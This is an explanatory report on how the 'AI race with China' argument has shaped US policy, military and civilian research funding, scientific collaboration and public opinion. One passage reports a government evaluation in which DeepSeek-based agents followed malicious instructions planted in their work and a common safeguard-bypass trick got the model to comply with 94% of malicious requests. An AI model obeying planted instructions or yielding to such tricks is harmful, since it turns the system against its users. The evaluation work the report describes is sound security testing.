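The administration did not consistently put the race first in its treatment of frontier models in 2026. In May the White House postponed an order on AI safety. In June, according to an article on the website of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, Trump signed one that created a "voluntary" framework for frontier developers. OpenAI had asked for roughly that kind of arrangement the year before. But in the same month the Commerce Department used its export control powers, on disputed legal grounds, to make Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide three days after their launch. A government that cared only about staying ahead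 would be unlikely to shut down one of its country's best models. The article portrays the shutdown as part of a campaign against a company whose chief executive had declined to support Trump.

Trump's response to calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026 is the clearest case of a decision-maker giving the race as his own reason for a policy. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and said that winning the race would help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Trump's allies also called the warnings overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

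David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, instead told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. He was probably taunting them, but taking his advice would have stopped American development while China's continued, which is what Trump said he wanted to avoid. Some members of the administration may worry more about government control of the industry than about China, and may talk about China because it is a more popular subject.

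### Denying chips and selling them

President Joe Biden's administration sought to win the race by keeping advanced chips away from China. The policy grew out of the National Security Commission's 2021 report and the work of a few officials, among them Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

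Biden's team also talked about bias, misinformation and job losses. But in January 2025 Axios reporters described years of private briefings in which every conversation came back to China. According to the account, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, officials had calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Officials emphasised the race more in private than in public, which suggests that it was more than a public slogan. However, a briefing for reporters isn't entirely private, and officials may have wanted to look tough.

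Trump's advisers still described AI as a race with China but reversed much of the policy. David Sacks said that America would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, data centres, models and applications. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI isn't close, the case for selling chips to China is stronger, since Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less need to develop their own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed and called export controls "misguided".

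The administration then allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the reason was commercial, as American technology companies had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. By November 2026 Washington was tightening its restrictions again.

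The premise that America must win the AI race can support both a policy and its opposite, so it can't be the whole reason for either. People who use it to justify a policy also need a definition of winning and at least one other belief about the world.

| Policy | What winning means | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chips | Reaching AGI first | AGI is near, and China can't replace the chips in time |
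| Sell American chips and models widely | Most countries use American AI | Buyers would otherwise build or choose Chinese products |
| Override state AI laws | Releasing better products sooner | State laws cause long delays |
| Spend more on military AI | Fielding better weapons | Lack of money is holding the armed forces back |
| Pass federal safety rules first | Setting rules that others adopt | Other countries would copy American rules |

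The last of these was roughly the position of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in June 2023. He feared that China would get ahead and decide how the world governed AI, so he wanted Congress to write American rules first. Cruz also cited China, but to argue against such rules. The real disagreements are about the beliefs in the right-hand column, most of which can be checked. Researchers can measure how quickly Huawei's chips are improving, or how long a state law delays a product, without deciding whether there is a race.

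### What people saw in DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and politicians in both parties quickly drew lessons from it. Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But the order mainly required developers to report safety tests of their largest models, and after more than a year under it, OpenAI was still one to four months ahead of DeepSeek.

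Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied these reactions in *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*, which they summarise in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). They compared four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: U.S. government documents, articles on the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each group of writers tended to see something different in the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek had used.

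A House committee treated the chips as evidence of a gap in the export controls. Xinhua's writers saw the controls as a failed blockade that had only forced Chinese companies to innovate. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

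Liu and Widder argue that claims about the race justify restrictions and spending, whose results then serve as evidence for those claims. American controls led Nvidia to design the weaker H800 chip for China, the Chinese company DeepSeek used it successfully, and American officials concluded that the controls should be tighter. DeepSeek's R1 model also seemed to show that a good model needed less computing power than people had thought, yet American officials responded by calling for more energy and faster construction of data centres.

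This pattern makes the race argument hard to test. If DeepSeek had failed, supporters of the controls could have said the controls were working and should continue. But a policy isn't wrong just because people would support it whatever happened. A government that discovers a hole in its controls may have good reason to close it.

The study is more informative about officials than about the public. People who discuss AI models on Reddit and Zhihu are unusually interested in technology, and Zhihu's moderators work under Chinese censorship. Liu and Widder also label each set of texts by its dominant theme, which hides disagreement within it. Their conclusion that enthusiasts in both countries are skeptical of the race framing is plausible for the people they studied, but they didn't study the wider public.

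Their Chinese material also complicates the claim that the race is an American invention. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front. The research firm Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had posted about DeepSeek as a challenge to American dominance in the days before the stock market fell, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about a race to superintelligence, which these posts don't seem to have discussed, but Chinese officials were plainly willing to compare China's standing in AI with America's.

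### Who gains from the argument

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale sells data and AI services to the armed forces, and in 2022 it won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. Palantir, whose chief executive has also argued that America must dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

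Wang's figure was probably too high, though not absurd. The Georgetown estimate of Chinese military spending on AI in 2020 was about twice the Pentagon's request for 2021, and the two numbers may not cover the same kinds of spending. It is also unclear from the contracts whether fear of China persuaded the Pentagon to buy. Palantir was selling software to American intelligence agencies long before people commonly spoke of an AI race.

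Technology companies have also spent heavily on politics. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, has run television ads about the race. Some of the officials hearing these arguments used to work in the industry. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale.

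Companies first used the argument mainly to avoid regulation and later to ask for help as well. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, argues that presenting economic and security goals together as an arms race wins American AI companies the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews work by critics who make a similar point about defence contractors. But the companies' interests differ. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts exports, while Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors are short of chips, and each says that America will win by adopting its preferred policy.

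The critics have connections of their own. Liu discloses in her article that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the journalism centre where she is a resident. Hashim, one of her co-authors on *When the chips are down*, edits Transformer. Liu's article also covers the foundation itself. It gave money to RAND and to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which influenced Biden's chip policy, and paid for fellows who worked in Congress and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million.

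The funding doesn't seem to have made Liu lenient toward the foundation, since she names it among the groups that brought the race to AGI into Biden's White House. It could still have affected which arguments she found most objectionable. Coefficient Giving works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and people who want stricter rules for AI companies benefit if voters stop believing that the U.S. can't adopt such rules because of China.

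### Why the argument may still be right

None of these interests disproves the race argument. Nvidia would oppose export controls whether or not they made Americans safer, so its opposition is almost no evidence about whether they do.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative think tank, makes a case that doesn't depend on anyone's profits. NIPP (2026) argues that American companies would obey an international agreement on AI because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. The paper compares this expected cheating to Soviet behaviour during the Cold War. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of the treaty against biological weapons, but it largely kept to limits on missile launchers, which American satellites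 could count. The argument is therefore strong against an agreement that nobody can check, but much weaker against domestic rules that would protect Americans whatever China did.

Some advocates have also lost business because of their views. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based, and later said that this had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In February 2026, according to the article on the Economic Security Project's site, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had turned down. A company that talked about China only to win government contracts would presumably have accepted them too. In The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*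 (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he thinks that Amodei fears what authoritarian governments would do with AI, whereas Altman and Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one.

People who worry about AI safety have used the China argument for years, often in favour of caution. Matheny studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked on AI policy in Washington. In his farewell address, Biden asked for safeguards on AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. Many supporters of the chip controls hoped a longer lead would give developers more time to make their systems safe.

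People who didn't want to slow down at all also used this argument. In July 2023 Amodei warned the Senate that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, but he also said, as Abiri recounts, that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". When Amodei asked for a slowdown three years later, Trump responded with much the same argument.

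## How the race has shaped research

Officials who believe that AI is a race can also change what scientists study by moving money from one field to another, hiring companies for military work, giving a public laboratory new instructions, or making it harder to work with colleagues in China. Researchers may change their questions on their own, because they see which ones attract funding.

Budgets, mandates and publication records show fairly clearly when changes in research happened, but they rarely show why. A government that buys more drones may be worried about China or may have learned from the war in Ukraine. A scientist who stops writing papers with a Chinese colleague may fear an investigation, or the pandemic may have kept them apart.

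### Military budgets

The Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI funding between the 2021 and 2024 budgets. A cybersecurity executive told Fox News that the 2024 request would help the country keep pace with China in "the arms race of our generation". But the Pentagon asked for no increase for fiscal 2025, because Congress and the White House had agreed to cap spending in a deal on the national debt, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

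| Budget year | Amount requested | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2022 | $0.87 billion | AI |
| 2023 | No separate figure | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and joint command systems |
| 2027, research only | $2.2 billion | AI research and development |

The $58.5 billion isn't comparable with the older figures because $46 billion of it is for computing infrastructure, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon. The closest match to the older figures is probably the $2.2 billion for research and development, which is 22% more than the 2024 request. The Pentagon therefore wanted to spend about 21 times as much on computing infrastructure as on AI research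 and development.

Most of the $58.5 billion may never arrive, because $46 billion of it belongs to a $350 billion package that needs a separate act of Congress, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence in July and that the Senate didn't vote on a plan before the midterm elections. By late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for the package, Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons*. Without the package, at most $12.5 billion would remain.

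The Pentagon also wants far more money for drones than congressional committees have proposed. In late 2025 it dissolved Replicator, the drone programme it had announced as a counter to China, and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group had $225.9 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The House Appropriations Committee offered $1 billion, which is still more than four times the group's 2026 budget, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. Officials justified the request by citing lessons from recent wars, so China is only part of the explanation.

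Officials also classified the $54.6 billion as research and development, although about $17 billion of it would buy unmanned systems and more than $13 billion would pay for a logistics network. A growing research budget can therefore include little actual research. Meanwhile, the Army planned to cut its own science and technology spending from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, which MeriTalk describes as a retreat from early-stage research.

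These requests weaken Scharre's 2021 argument that AI takes up too little of defence budgets to count as an arms race. The $58.5 billion is 4% of the Pentagon's total request. Its purpose is less clear. On a slide about space and cyber forces in its *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Department of War promises to win the competition for "21st century technological dominance", while the overview book describes the aim towards China as a "balance of power", which a country can maintain without leading in every technology.

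Several AI companies have also become more willing to do military work. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, but it lifted its ban on using its AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI had changed its rules a year earlier to allow military use, and Meta offered its Llama models to American security agencies in November 2024, as the AI Now Institute recounts. These decisions made military research possible at companies that had avoided it, but they don't show how many researchers have changed what they work on.

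### Civilian science

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, according to Army Times. The Pentagon requested less than a quarter of that target for 2025.

NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition*, part of the commission's final report, proposed doubling the budget for civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, close to what the government spends on biomedical research. That schedule required $16 billion in 2025, but the government spent about $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the think tank CSIS. The government followed the commission's advice on restricting China's access to chips much more closely than its advice on funding American research.

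The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, is the clearest case of race framing in a civilian research programme. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in areas such as nuclear fusion and new materials. It compares the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project. The order provided no funding, but the department announced $320 million for related work that December.

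Six months before the order, the same administration had asked Congress for a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, but had promised to protect AI and quantum research. Congress refused most of the cut and gave the foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, about 3% less than the year before. The foundation had also cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants in 2025, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation.

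Fear of China may help explain why AI escaped these cuts, but it doesn't explain the cuts themselves, since people who worry about the race usually ask for more science. The framing seems to have affected how officials divided the research budget more than how large it was.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He gave reasons that do not depend on a race with China: the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

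Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its later research largely supports his claim. It has continued to test frontier models and has started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its researchers also helped run experiments with about 77,000 people on how well chatbots can change political opinions, a subject that fits the institute's old name at least as well as its new one.

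The American institute changed more. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that the institute had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners. The institute asked partners to work on reducing "ideological bias" and told one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI. This is unusually direct evidence that the arms race framing has influenced a research agenda.

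That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, search foreign systems for hidden flaws and help protect American companies from foreign regulation.

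In September 2025 the center published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, whatever the motive for the test. The center has also examined American products, working with its British counterpart to find security flaws in OpenAI's. But its duty to defend American companies abroad gives it a reason to be less forthcoming about their failures.

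### Working with Chinese scientists

The U.S. Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of university scientists, often for failing to disclose Chinese connections, and several cases collapsed before the department ended the programme in February 2022. The initiative covered every field and mainly targeted the theft of secrets, so its effects are evidence about rivalry with China in general and only indirectly about the AI race.

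*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. People worried about investigations may have been more likely to answer, and a single survey can't show how much attitudes had changed. But Xie's team also traced scientists' employers through more than 200 million papers and found that moves from the United States to China had risen steadily.

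*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia et al., 2024) compares American life scientists who had worked with partners in China to those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigations in 2018, the first group became less productive, and the difference was larger in citations than in the number of papers. This comparison is better evidence of cause than the survey, though the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

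*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, found losses on both sides. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. The pandemic can't explain either change. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States also became 2% to 6% less productive. Researchers in China cited American work less but were about as productive as before.

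Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. After it began, the average quality of their papers fell, and they moved towards more basic research. The initiative seems to have affected which questions some scientists chose, probably in a way that U.S. officials had not planned.

AI researchers in the United States and China seldom work together. *WIRED* counted 141 papers with authors in both countries among the 5,290 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. That was 2.7%, compared with 3.0% the year before, so there is little sign of a recent collapse in collaboration. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues (2024) analysed more than five million AI papers and found that joint work by the two countries had a greater impact than comparable work by either without the other. This may be because stronger researchers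 are more likely to find foreign partners.

Some limits on collaboration do single out advanced technology. A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement but restricted it to basic research, excluding critical technologies such as AI. These rules are better evidence than the China Initiative that technological competition has narrowed what scientists can do together.

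### Counting chips instead of weapons

American officials have tried to control AI mainly by controlling computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this approach misses many of the systems most likely to become weapons. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to build it.

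The focus on computing power grew out of the finding that language models improved predictably as developers gave them more computing power and data. Ben Buchanan, who later worked in Biden's White House, argued that computing power gave the United States a more lasting advantage than the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Officials can count chips and inspect shipments, but they can't easily see what an army intends to do with a program. Biden's 2023 order on AI therefore singled out models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a twenty-fifth of that number.

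Many military systems need far less computing power than large language models (LLMs). Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukrainian forces use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest LLMs, running on devices with roughly a fourteenth of the power of one Nvidia H200 chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a program to find radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. They think a cheap drone that reliably destroys an expensive ship or tank may matter more in a war than a much larger general-purpose model.

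Their other objection is that the government never said exactly what it wanted to prevent, which made export rules easy to bargain away. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips and models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the rule. It cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not address the weapons the rule was meant to stop. When the administration later allowed sales of H200 chips to China, it took a share of the revenue.

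Gupta and Reddie think the focus on computing power mostly helps big technology companies. These companies can afford the paperwork and secure buildings that rules on computing power require, while small laboratories often can't. They also own the systems that regulators need to examine, which gives them influence over which risks get attention. Poorer countries have less access to chips but remain exposed to imported surveillance tools that need few of them. Yet the biggest companies don't always benefit. Nvidia has opposed export controls, and complaints from industry helped bring down the January 2025 rule.

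Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponised AI by what people intend to do with it or what it can readily do. A program for monitoring crops wouldn't count if it needed extensive retraining to find tanks. Independent testers would give systems realistic tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or breaking into a test network, and record what hardware each task required. If a cluster of ordinary chips were enough, the Commerce Department would have to change its limits. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the tests on a secure public computing system. The plan would give academic researchers like themselves work and equipment.

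Gupta and Reddie's examples show that small systems can be dangerous, but the use of Claude in Maven and the hacking ability of Mythos Preview show that large ones can be too. They accept that computing power matters and object only to defining danger by it. A harder problem for their plan is that better tests wouldn't necessarily make control possible. Even if officials could measure the threat precisely, no chip restriction would stop a targeting program that runs on a cheap device anyone can buy.

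### Which questions gain support

The race has created demand for research on who makes chips, how smugglers move them, and how many a rival has. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Rivalry with China only partly explains that grant, since the foundation was also interested in catastrophic risks.

The race has also benefited research on verification. In one proposal, a trusted computer sends a chip a signal and times the reply to estimate how far away the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In its AI Action Plan, the White House recommended exploring such location checks to enforce export controls. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep occasional records of the models they train, so that inspectors could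 check whether a developer had broken an agreed limit. Verification research could therefore help Washington deny chips to China or help both countries verify compliance with a treaty.

Critics say other areas of research have been neglected. Gupta and Reddie name small military systems and surveillance in poorer countries. Misinformation and fairness also belong on the list, given the cancelled NSF grants and the American institute's new instructions. Defensive work, such as repairing weak encryption, may also lose out when officials value being ahead. The cancelled grants and the terms deleted from the institute's instructions are documented, but it is much harder to show that the race caused the neglect, because the Trump administration opposed research on diversity and misinformation for domestic political reasons.

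### Rivalry as a patron of science

Rivalry has sometimes been very good for science. After Sputnik, Congress raised the NSF's budget from about $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959 and nearly $500 million by 1968. The Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA, paid for early AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford and for the network that became the internet. ARPA often let researchers choose their own problems, so some of the basic science behind today's AI exists because Americans feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

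Military research can also increase private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in defence spending to estimate the causal effect. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. *Moonshot*, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley's study of the space race, found that NASA's research contracts helped manufacturers grow, but only by about as much as other kinds of government spending would have.

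Military funding can also change what a field studies. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that this funding had drawn American physicists towards techniques and devices the armed forces could use, at the expense of more fundamental questions. Other historians replied that physicists had kept more control over their work than he suggested. In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military purpose.

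The present rivalry has so far brought less money for research than earlier rivalries did. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which its supporters presented as an answer to China, provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip factories. It also authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, but Congress had to approve that money separately each year. For 2026 the act authorised nearly $18 billion, about twice what the NSF received.

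## Surveys and experiments on the race argument

Politicians who cite a race with China to defend a budget or oppose a rule usually assume that voters want the country to win. Pollsters can ask Americans whether they believe the two countries are in a race and whether they would give up safety rules for a lead. But a poll can't show whether the race argument changed anyone's mind, because respondents who say China must not get ahead may have thought so for years. To test the argument's effect, researchers have to present it to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from another.

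### Who Americans think is ahead

In 2025, Gallup surveyed adults across the United States in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI. Vigers and Lall wrote two reports on the results. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States. Only 15% were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

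Many Americans think the United States is already behind China in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. The best American models were several months ahead at the time, so by that measure three times as many people picked the wrong country as the right one. Some may have been thinking of factories and robots, where China does lead.

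In 2018, long before DeepSeek became famous, 52% of Americans surveyed already rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of American research, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. People in allied countries increasingly see China as the leader too, Dahlkamp (2026) reports in *People around the world see a winner on AI*. So a politician who warns that the country is falling behind has a receptive audience, as Kennedy had in 1960.

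How much Americans seem to care about leading in AI depends on how pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing" AI and offered five answers, from "extremely" to "not at all" important.

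| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% important |
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 people | Being the world leader in AI development and use | 72% chose 6 or more, 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 people | Being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |

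RAND called its result "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. Its 72% would fall to about 56% if it counted only scores of 8 or more. Pew's 43% counts only people who answered "extremely" or "very". Adding those who answered "somewhat" raises it to 77%, close to the other two surveys' figures. Most Americans would like their country to lead, and perhaps half of them feel strongly about it. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans answered "extremely" or "very", compared with 34% of Democrats, and the share among people over 65 was more than twice the share among people under 30.

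RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China leading. It concluded that enthusiasm for the technology drives support for an American lead, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from people's general view of China. That is plausible, though a survey taken at one time can't show what caused either opinion. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Optimism about what AI will do for jobs and the economy fell over the same period.

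### Choosing between rules and speed

Gallup's 2025 survey also asked people to choose between two government priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Nine percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose keeping the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner in the survey exists to help the United States compete with China, so it had little reason to want this result. But the question didn't mention China, and people may be more willing to support existing rules than new ones.

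When the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but a majority also wanted stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness.

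Poll results can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of paired choices. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when it was paired with a different policy. Overriding state AI laws, which the administration has repeatedly tried to do, was the least popular proposal, with 16% support.

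Other poll sponsors have interests too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection. The poll's results resemble those of Gallup and Change Research, whose partners and customers have different interests, so the sponsors' interests probably don't explain the preference for rules.

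It is less clear how much people would give up for those rules. Gallup and Change Research didn't tell respondents how much of its lead the country would lose, and voters might accept a short delay but not a long one. Respondents also give up nothing by answering a poll, and few people choose a member of Congress on this question alone.

### Officials and AI researchers

National security professionals are more divided than the public. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and 87% of the respondents worked or had worked for the U.S. government. Asked about speed and safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The share leaning towards speed was about three times the 9% in Gallup's survey of the public, although Gallup offered no middle option and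 worded its fast option more strongly. Only 2% of the professionals strongly favoured speed.

Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. When asked to describe AI's opportunities in their own words, more respondents wrote about preventing a conflict than about winning one, but a vocal minority insisted that the real benefit was American primacy.

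These professionals weren't a random sample of officials, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who work in national security simply equate a lead with safety.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) compared the views of 120 AI researchers and 400 registered voters. The voters were more likely to want AI development to slow down, but more than half of each group wanted international bodies or treaties to manage the risks. The researchers were a small fraction of the 8,000 invited, and those with strong views about risk may have been more likely to reply.

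### Seven countries, including China

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented policies and ask which they prefer. The features of each policy vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice. Because several features change at once, it is also harder for people to give the answer they think sounds best.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally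 or internationally.

People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety. This figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. It implies that when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were about a quarter as large. Safety's advantage is clear but much smaller than the 80% to 9% in Gallup's poll. Inattention may explain some of the difference, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they had read a question properly, and the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

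Chinese respondents supported regulation more strongly than those in any other country surveyed, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States. They also leaned slightly towards safety over innovation, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). The preference became statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference of any country for government over company rules. They also preferred national to international rules, especially for warfare.

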